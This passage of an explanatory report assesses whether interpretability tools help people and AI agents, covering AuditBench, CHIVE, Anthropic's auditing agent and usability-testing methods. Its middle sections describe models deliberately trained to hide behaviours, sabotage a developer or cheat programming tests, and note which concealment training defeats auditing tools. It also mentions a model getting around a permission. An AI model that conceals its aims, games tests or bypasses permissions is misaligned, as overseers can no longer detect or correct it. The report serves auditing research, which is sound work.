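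The evidence for over-reliance is more direct, because researchers can separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues did this and found losses that the average had hidden, because people followed wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation. The result doesn't show why they did so. They may have found the explanation persuasive, or they may have been unable to judge it and trusted the AI anyway.

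Lack of training is the hardest explanation to assess. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. In one of them, Bansal's, participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and explanations still brought no significant gain. But they spent only about 13 minutes on the whole experiment. The fraud analysts had professional experience, but that doesn't mean they knew how to use a SHAP chart. None of these experiments randomly assigned some users to thorough training with the tool and others to none. Without such a comparison, a builder who finds no uplift can't tell whether to train the users or change the tool.

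## AI agents as users of interpretability tools

Comparing trained users with untrained ones takes many users, and human experts are scarce while AI agents are plentiful. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, choosing which software to run and reading the output. Researchers now test interpretability tools on agents, partly as inexpensive substitutes for people and partly because agents have started to use the tools for real work.

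In practice, agents use interpretability tools mostly for auditing. Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know whether it has unwanted tendencies, and finding out takes skilled researchers a long time. Anthropic used agents in its assessment of Claude 4 in 2025. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and didn't flag two harmless ones. This was an easy version of the problem, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide the sabotage.

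*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, describes agents that would correct a model as well as interpret it. In its example, a medical model gives too much weight to a patient's cough and too little to a long flight, so it favours a lung infection over jet lag. The agent would choose an interpretability tool to find this error, then correct it by steering the relevant SAE features.

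Agents are also convenient test users. A person who has learned the answer to an auditing game can't play it again, but an agent can start every run from the same state. A tool's builder can therefore run an agent 16 times with the tool and 16 times without it, and compare the success rates. Because every run uses the same agent, the comparison gives a good estimate of how much the tool helps that agent on that model, but little evidence of how much it would help other agents or people.

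### Anthropic's 2025 auditing agent

In 2025 Anthropic built an agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic gave the agent the same hidden-objective game it had earlier set for four human teams. In one investigation, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed this.

Under realistic conditions, the agent solved the game in 13% of individual runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and used an outer loop to collect their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

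If runs succeed independently, the chance that at least one of n runs finds the answer is

1 − (1 − 0.13)ⁿ

The chance that at least one run gets the right answer is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten, but something still has to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new one. According to Anthropic, interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning, but one game with one hidden objective can't show that this holds for other models.

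### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on many models instead of one. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests.

The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. One model in each pair saw only examples of good concealment, while the other also saw confessions marked as bad, which made it harder to audit.

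The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched. There were 16 runs for each target model in each configuration, or 11,648 audits in total.

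| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering, which pushes the model's internal states towards honest answers | 22.3% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester that stages conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
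| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer for it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, it continues plain text with no conversation. None of these methods requires access to the model's internals. In the scaffolded versions, the agent can give a hint in ordinary language, another model writes 20 or 100 different inputs, and the agent gets all the results at once.

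The 58.0% success rate depends heavily on how the researchers made the models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs on models trained on documents, depending on the concealment training. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce them when it continues plain text, which would explain the high rates. The four groups are the same size, so the overall figure implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations.

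(Sheshadri and colleagues have revised their results. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues gave a success rate of about 37% for chat alone. They later found that about a ninth of the examples in one kind of concealment training taught the model to write the user's part, so they retrained those models and ran the experiments again.)

### Tools that read or change internal states

Five of the configurations gave the agent tools that work on the model's internals: SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states.

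On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering was 11 points worse than chat on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

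The gains didn't extend to harder targets. On models trained on conversations with the weaker concealment training, the success rate stayed at about 34%. Against the stronger concealment training, agents with these tools scored 3 to 4 points worse on average than agents that could only chat.

SAEs did help considerably with one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of the easiest models, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE's output included features about AI governance and criticism of governmental systems, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed.

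This example is weaker evidence than it looks. Sheshadri and colleagues picked it from 672 combinations of model and tool, some of which would show a large difference by chance. The model was also one of the 12 they had used to tune their tools. Activation oracles found the behaviour in 14 runs and two of the scaffolded prompting tools found it in 15, so the SAE wasn't the best way to find it.

Some readers took the results as bad news for interpretability. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *AuditBench* pointed out that the researchers had trained the models to resist questioning but not to resist tools that read their internals. That should have favoured the internal tools, yet they mostly failed to beat prompting. Another commenter agreed that this counts against current methods, but thought that much better ones may exist because researchers have tried few of the possibilities. Both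 commenters seem right, but anyone choosing a tool today is limited to current methods.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool's output separately. In one test, a language model read all the output at once and guessed the behaviour. In another, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap". They give three reasons for the gap, which resemble the human difficulties described in earlier sections.

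Agents left good tools unused or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never called it. The scaffolded version reliably revealed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version succeeded on these in only about 15% of runs. When agents used prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have written anyway. These failures closely resemble the gulf of execution, because the operation existed but the agent failed to turn its goal into a useful call.

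Other tools diverted the agents' search with irrelevant output. With honesty steering, models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have. The agents investigated these confessions, even though they appeared whether or not they were true and so couldn't help an auditor decide if a model was misaligned. The agents also couldn't avoid the tool, because it replaced ordinary chat and returned a steered answer next to every normal one.

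Petri's summaries had a more mixed effect. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents that read them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. The summaries helped agents find a tendency to defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone), but made them less likely to find a concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, against 60). The single average of 30.9% does not show these opposite effects.

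Even relevant output didn't always lead to the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The SAE showed a related feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't test for cheating. Similarly, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents attributed this to sycophancy.

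This resembles the gulf of evaluation. The agents are like the data scientists who saw the spike at age 38 and didn't ask what caused it. It also partly resembles the gulf of goal formation, because the agent has to decide what to ask next.

The comparison between agents and people is only an analogy, because they can fail to use a tool for different reasons. A person may overlook a badly placed button. An agent has a description of every tool in its context, so if it doesn't call one, the reason may be a habit from its training or the wording of its instructions. Builders can use the gulfs that human users face to think of fixes to try with agents, but an agent's failure isn't evidence that people would fail for the same reason.

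### Adapting tools for agents

Scaffolding closes part of the gap by doing some of the agent's work, but Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison doesn't show which part of the scaffolding helps. The auxiliary model writes more varied inputs than the agent would, but it also runs up to 100 of them in one call, where the plain tool runs one. Some of the gain may come from seeing more of the model's behaviour. A plain tool that ran the agent's own prompt 100 times would be a useful control.

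Tools that read internal states produce raw output that is too long and noisy for an agent, so it has to be filtered first. The SAE tool took 50 fixed prompts and kept the 50 most active features at every token. If each prompt had 40 tokens, this would give the agent 100,000 labels. A language model therefore removed features about grammar and other low-level features, then dropped every position whose remaining features had no common theme.

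The researchers chose this filter's cut-off by checking which value kept the most evidence of behaviours they already knew about. This is a reasonable way to tune a tool, but an auditor of a real model can't do the same without knowing the behaviour in advance. The filter could also discard the one feature that matters if it is active among unrelated ones. Because the tool always uses the same 50 prompts, the agent can't use it to examine a conversation that looks suspicious.

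Giving an agent more operations doesn't necessarily help either. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's labelling study, an agent that could run causal experiments and revise its labels did no better than Delphi.

### Predicting whether an edit will matter

AuditBench tests whether a tool helps an agent find a behaviour, while Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether it helps an agent explain one. They judged explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which means that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model would do if the input were different.

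In one of their examples, a user showed Google's Gemma-3-27B a script with a function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second. Gemma gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but it is actually 2 to 11. If the parameter names caused the error, renaming them should prevent it. Changing the names to `a` and `b` reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

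Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation with a system called CHIVE. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a stronger model flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

Karvonen and colleagues used at most four experiments from each investigation and turned each experiment into a claim that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was at most 15. They left out the cases in between, where chance could easily decide the answer. When the rate is around 50%, the difference between two samples of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims are plausible because they come from ideas that the investigating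 agent had thought worth testing.

A second agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's internal states: an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an internal state in free text.

The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

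| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool gave better results than reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini's results clearly worse. The same was true for a second target model. Allowing more calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight search in which another model tried to improve each tool's prompts and settings.

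The tools changed the predictors' answers on between 8% and 16% of claims. With the NLA, most changes were to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The NLA's descriptions helped the predictor in some cases and misled it in others. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of code, `*&a5`, as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned optimization but not the surrounding code, so the predictor correctly inferred that the fragment alone would produce the same mistake. In another case, Gemma requested data for "xqc", a famous streamer the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool, but the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, which led the predictor away from the correct explanation.

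The NLA descriptions probably gave no uplift because they rarely linked the part of the prompt in question to the behaviour. They usually mentioned both, but both were already visible in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check every description the predictor had requested for 479 true claims. For only three claims (0.6%) did it find an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour. When they checked the descriptions for every token, the figure was 1.2%.

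Weaker hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could get from the conversation. This analysis covers only the NLA, so the other two tools may have failed for different reasons.

### Why auditing games gave a better result

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their finding with auditing games, where they say the same kinds of tools clearly helped. AuditBench supports this for activation oracles on some models, but hardly at all for SAEs. Their explanation for the remaining difference is a good one.

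Training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to leave traces in its internal states that are unrelated to the current prompt. For example, if an auditor asks a model about its goals and finds features about AI regulation, those features are an obvious lead because the question doesn't account for them. An auditor can look for such out-of-place concepts without understanding how the model works.

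The strategy doesn't help explain Gemma's mistake about `randomNum`. The cause was in the prompt, so features about minimums and maximums would be active whether or not the parameter names had caused the error. The user needs to know how the names affected the answer, which a list of active concepts doesn't show.

The agents' tasks also differ. AuditBench's agent isn't told which behaviour to look for, so a tool can help by suggesting where to look. CHIVE's predictor is given a behaviour and a possible cause, and must judge whether the cause is real. Karvonen and colleagues argue that suggesting causes is the easier part once someone has noticed the behaviour. They asked two older Claude models to guess the cause in four published cases where an NLA had suggested one, giving them only a description of the behaviour. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses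 in at least six of ten attempts.

### How far the results carry

The 56 models in AuditBench are artificial. If narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, tools may do worse on a tendency that emerged gradually in ordinary training. The scoring is also generous, because a real auditor with ten guesses would have to find out which one was right.

A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. Much stronger agents got no uplift in CHIVE, which gives some reason for doubt. But CHIVE used a different task, so these two studies don't show how a stronger agent would do in AuditBench.

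CHIVE allowed only tools that read internal states. Karvonen and colleagues had to exclude activation patching and steering, because a predictor that can change the model could more or less run the experiment it is supposed to predict. The null result doesn't apply to those methods. It also isn't clear how much better than 0.81 anyone could do without running the experiment.

People don't need a tool to predict the effect of an edit they can try, so CHIVE is a stand-in for questions that are harder to check. Anthropic uses tools of this kind in the reports it publishes with new models, for example to argue that a model viewed getting around a permission as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such behaviours are more sophisticated than a coding mistake and may have clearer internal representations. They still conclude that causal claims based on these tools' output are only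 suggestive evidence. That seems right until a tool improves performance on a task where someone can check the answer.

Whether any of this applies to people is much less certain. An agent can read thousands of feature labels without getting bored, and it has no trouble with a chart bar that a person would have to scroll down to see. But Anthropic found that its agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't, and said this limits what the agents can show about which tools would help human auditors.

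Some findings about agents probably transfer to people better than others. If a tool's output lacks the information needed to answer the question, as the NLA's nearly always did, people can't find it there either, though they might make better use of the hints. Findings about whether agents call a tool often enough, or notice the one informative label in a list, transfer less well because these behaviors depend on the user. To find out whether uplift for agents predicts uplift for people, researchers would have to give both the same task, with and without the tool.

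## How to test whether a tool is usable

When a tool doesn't improve people's results, its builder needs to know which step in using it failed, so a test should record how people used the tool as well as how well they did. Suppose the bank has a new dashboard that can compare districts and wants to know whether its analysts can use it to check loan models before release.

### A test protocol

1. Name the users and their goal. The bank's users are analysts who review loan models. They need to find out whether a model gives applicants with the same finances different scores in different districts, and to hold it back if the gap exceeds a limit (say 0.05) that the bank sets in advance.
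2. Build tasks with known answers. The bank can train one model that penalizes certain districts and one that doesn't, then check both by scoring the same finances in every district. Analysts need to see both kinds, because otherwise someone who calls every model unfair would get a perfect score. They should also have to name the penalized districts, since a guess between yes and no is right half the time.
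3. Randomly assign people to three groups. One uses the dashboard, another uses whatever analysts work with today, and the third uses the dashboard with corrupted explanations. All three get the same tasks and time limit.
4. Record each step of use. Analysts write down what they are trying to find out before they open the tool. The software then logs every operation, its settings and its response time.
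5. Measure the final decision. Each analyst decides whether to release the model and rates her confidence. Comprehension questions come afterwards, because they could draw her attention to parts of the display she would have ignored. Anyone who runs out of time counts as unsuccessful.

Chen and Talwalkar recommend a similar order. They start from a concrete use and compare explanations with baselines that have none.

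The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on a photographed plate. People were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with an AI's recommendation, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. The recommendation and explanation together improved accuracy by 28 percentage points over no help, but by only 6 over the recommendation alone.

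The test includes corrupted explanations because people may respond to the mere presence of a reason. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, cite a 1978 experiment on "placebic" explanations, in which people let someone jump the queue for a copying machine about as readily for an empty reason as for a real one, at least when the favour was small. To corrupt an explanation, the bank could rearrange the feature names, as Kaur and colleagues did with their charts, or show the scores of a different model. The display must otherwise look the same.

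If analysts decide equally well with genuine and corrupted explanations, the content of the explanations isn't helping them. If analysts with corrupted explanations do worse than analysts without the dashboard, they are relying on the explanations, and a faulty one could mislead them. Testers should tell participants about the corruption afterwards and never use corrupted explanations for decisions about real applicants.

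### One measure for each point of failure

| Point of failure | Measure | Result that locates the fault there |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an operation | Share of users who run an operation that could answer the question, judged against a list written beforehand | Few do, but most succeed when told which one to run |
| Response time | Median and longest wait, and number of requests per user | Users make more requests and decide better when the results are precomputed |
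| Relevance of the output | Whether the output differs between test models with different correct answers | The output is the same for both models |
| Comprehension | Questions about the model's behaviour that have known answers | Users have a relevant output in front of them but answer wrongly |
| Decision | Share of correct decisions, counted separately for faulty and sound models | Users understand the output but decide no better than people without the tool |
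| Confidence | Average confidence in correct and in wrong decisions | Users are about as confident when they are wrong |

The relevance check needs no participants, so it should come first.

The other measures need careful interpretation, because only people who succeed at one step reach the next. Suppose 15 of 40 analysts run a suitable operation, and 12 of those 15 read the resulting chart correctly. That 80% may overstate how easy the chart is to read, because those 15 are probably the more skilled analysts. To test the chart itself, the bank can randomly assign another 40 analysts to start with the right chart already on the screen. If only 16 of them read it correctly, both the chart and the way analysts choose an operation need work.

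Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, combined correctness and confidence in one score. Their 231 participants watched clips of a simulated self-driving car and predicted its next actions, first without an explanation and then with one. Each of the four predictions counted as plus the participant's confidence if it was right and minus her confidence if it was wrong, on a scale from 0.2 to 1:

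score = sum with the explanation − sum without it

Suppose someone gets one prediction right and three wrong both times, while her confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Her sum falls from 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 to 0.8 − 2.4 = −1.6, so her score, the change in the sum, is −0.8. The measure usefully penalizes her for becoming surer of her mistakes. But someone with three right and one wrong, and the same rise in confidence, would score +0.8 without changing any answers. Testers should therefore also report the number of correct answers.

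### What the standard questionnaires measure

The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke introduced in 1986, has ten statements that users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). According to *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2014), a US government guide, users fill it in immediately after the test, and the statements alternate between positive and negative so that people don't answer without thinking.

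Hyzy, Bond and colleagues (2022), in *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps*, set out the scoring. For odd-numbered statements, subtract 1 from the answer. For even-numbered statements, subtract the answer from 5. Then add up the points and multiply by 2.5. Here is how one analyst's answers might look, with the statements shortened:

| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
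| 1. I would use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical support | 3 | 2 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 3 | 2 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt very confident | 5 | 4 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 3 | 2 |

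The points add up to 28, so her score is 28 × 2.5 = 70, which is not a percentage. The usual benchmark is 68, the average over 446 studies of many kinds of product, with a standard deviation of 12.5. She therefore finds the dashboard about as usable as people find most software. The average depends on the kind of software. Hyzy and colleagues found averages of 83 for physical activity apps and 61 for first-aid apps. PatchLens's scores were below 68, but we can't tell from that how it compares with other interpretability tools.

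Users should know what they are rating. In a loan system, "the system" could mean the model, the explanation or the whole website. Sovrano and Vitali replaced "system" with "explanatory system" and asked people to consider only the effort of answering the quiz. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) compares two tools for explaining security warnings. Its scale uses the word "tool", and participants filled it in once after using each tool.

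NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, measures how demanding a task felt to the user. NASA developed it in the 1980s. Users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and compare these six factors in pairs to show which contributed more to the workload. The score is the average of the ratings, weighted by those comparisons.

A low workload isn't always good. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, people with ready-made charts reported less mental effort and gave fewer correct answers than the control group.

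Neither questionnaire can show whether users understood anything, because none of the ratings has a right answer. Even the performance rating in NASA-TLX is the user's own opinion. An analyst who mistakes log-odds for percentages can honestly report that the dashboard was easy and that she did well. Her mistake may also raise the SUS score. If she had felt unsure and rated her confidence 3 instead of 5, her score would have been 65, below the benchmark.

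Tambwekar and Gombolay's results show that usefulness ratings can be a poor guide to understanding. People who got a simplified text rated it more useful than others rated a decision tree, but people with the tree predicted more of the car's actions correctly. The text also did worse relative to the tree as people's experience in computer science increased, although only 46 participants had any. A test on programmers might therefore favour a format that suits loan officers badly.

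The questionnaires are still worth using for what they do measure. People may abandon a tool that improves their decisions if it exhausts them.

### How many people to test

Suppose 60% of analysts identify the penalized districts without the dashboard, and the bank wants to be able to detect a rise to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, so a standard approximation gives

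people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 ≈ 78

The bank therefore needs about 80 people per group, or 240 in total with the corrupted-explanation group. Detecting a smaller rise, from 60% to 70%, takes about 350 per group. Haag's review found that adding explanations to AI advice had an average benefit of 0.09 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take about 1,900 per group.

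Giving each person more tasks adds less evidence than the number of answers implies, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Buçinca and colleagues found a statistically significant gain from 68% to 74% (p = 0.02), but their test seems to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. The group without explanations had only 19 people, so the evidence for the gain is weaker than the p-value suggests.

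Few banks have 240 analysts who review models, but a study of ten is too small to measure a rise in the success rate from 60% to 80%. If eight of the ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. An extreme result can still be informative. If none of the ten finds a suitable operation, the true rate is probably below 31%, and the bank has good reason to redesign the menu.

Ten people are also enough to find most of the common problems. If a problem affects 30% of users, the chance that at least one of ten runs into it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. For a problem that affects 10%, the chance is 65%.

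Average SUS scores from such small groups are very imprecise. *Improving the User Interface and Guiding the Development of Effective Training Material* gives the individual scores of 12 people who tested a dashboard for clinical research. The scores ranged from 15 to 100, with a mean of 61.5. The 95% confidence interval for that mean is about 46 to 77, so the dashboard's true average could be well below or well above the benchmark.

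Lincroft and colleagues are right that their SUS score, from nine respondents, doesn't measure usability. They say it locates problems instead, but a total score can't do that. *An augmented reality interface to control a collaborative robot in rehab* makes the same point about the SUS and recommends also recording completion times and rates. In the PatchLens pilot, the useful information came from what students wrote about their difficulties. A builder with ten users should spend most of the session watching them work and asking where they got stuck.

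### When an easier test gives a different answer

Testers often replace the real task with an easier one, called a proxy task. A common choice is to have people predict the AI's output from its explanation. Buçinca and colleagues compared this proxy task with a real decision in experiments on plates of food. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

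In the proxy experiment, participants knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, they made the decision themselves and could use or ignore the AI's advice.

| | Predicting the AI's decision (183 people) | Making the decision (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | Similar plates 3.55, ingredients 3.40 | Similar plates 3.44, ingredients 3.68 |
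| Preferred similar plates | 62% | 37% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake | Similar plates 40%, ingredients 41% | Similar plates 63%, ingredients 48% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that proxy tasks and subjective measures can both mislead. Their case against subjective measures is clearer. When people made real decisions, most preferred the ingredient lists, even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. The proxy task did not reveal this difference in accuracy, but people doing it happened to prefer the better explanation, so a builder who relied on it could have made the right choice by luck.

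The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, though only with this one kind of task. They suggest the results differ because a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it. This is plausible, so a realistic test must let people ignore the tool.

Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people did the real task while saying what they were thinking, eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them pay more attention, but the 11 were mostly graduate students, which may instead explain the difference. Still, it makes sense to use thinking aloud in small early sessions and leave it out when measuring decisions. Testers can play back a screen recording afterwards and ask about it.

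Sokol and Vogt criticize user studies more broadly, arguing that researchers reuse questionable procedures or invent new ones for each study, and neglect the setting in which people will use the explanation, so nobody can compare the results. Many studies also test a whole tool at once. If the tool fails, the researchers can't tell whether the algorithm produced a false explanation or the display confused people. Even if it succeeds, people may have been persuaded by something false.

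They propose testing the parts separately before the whole, as software engineers do. For the bank, this would mean checking the district comparison against the test models without users, then testing whether analysts can read the chart, and only then running the full protocol. This would prevent a faulty algorithm from spoiling an expensive study.

Sokol and Vogt go further and propose that a new algorithm for an established type of explanation, such as counterfactuals, needs only technical checks, because researchers have already tested the type on people. That conflicts with their view that results often don't carry over to new settings. In the hospital project, the general method was well established, but the design still included an instruction to clinicians to eliminate past emergency visits. The bank can rely on other people's tests of an algorithm, but it should still test the finished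 tool with its own analysts.

### What simulated users can and can't replace

Studies with real users take a lot of resources. For example, the fraud analysts in the study that Chen and Talwalkar describe had to take time off from their regular work to participate. Chen and Talwalkar therefore suggest narrowing down the candidate tools with tests that need fewer resources before running a study with real users and tasks.

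One of their less demanding tests, SimEvals, trains a machine-learning model on exactly what a user would see. For fraud detection, the inputs are the transaction, the fraud model's score and the explanation, and the SimEval learns to predict whether the transaction was fraudulent. If it does no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably adds little useful information. SimEval results matched the negative result of the fraud study. But a trained model may pick up patterns across thousands of explanations that no analyst would notice, so a good result doesn't show that people would benefit. Chen and Talwalkar recommend SimEvals only for choosing what to test on people.

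Other researchers use language models to simulate the participants. *ConSim* (2025) does this to compare concept-based explanations at a scale that would be impractical with people. It presents the results as an approximation that can justify a later human study, and cites earlier evidence that conclusions from simulated and real users tend to agree. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that this evidence came from a single study and didn't test whether simulated users rank several designs correctly. Its own comparison covered 14 models and five studies of explanations, and agreement with people varied by model and task.

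A test with simulated users can get success rates wrong and still rank designs correctly, as long as the error is similar for each design. Suppose 60% of real users succeed with design A and 65% with design B. If simulated users succeed 80% of the time with A and 85% with B, the builder still picks the right design, but if they succeed 80% of the time with A and 78% with B, the builder picks the wrong one. Adding another thousand simulated users wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same wrong difference more precisely.

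Studies outside explainability also give reasons for caution about simulated participants. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared 30 people with simulations by GPT-4o, an older model. GPT-4o showed signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating people accurately, though the paper doesn't extend this finding to simulated participants in general. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated users of chat agents with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and calls the simulated users unreliable proxies. Sokol and Vogt doubt that language models can stand in for users at all, because each setting is too specific.

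Simulated users can help answer questions about a tool's output, such as whether it contains the information needed for an answer, but they are a poor guide to whether a tired loan officer will look at a chart or trust it too much.

If a cheap test rejects a good design, the mistake is harder to correct than if it passes a bad one, because nobody is likely to test the rejected design again, while the study with real users can still catch the bad one. The bank should therefore use cheap tests mainly to reject designs with clear faults, such as a false explanation or a chart that is the same for fair and unfair models, and choose among the rest based on the decisions its analysts make with them.
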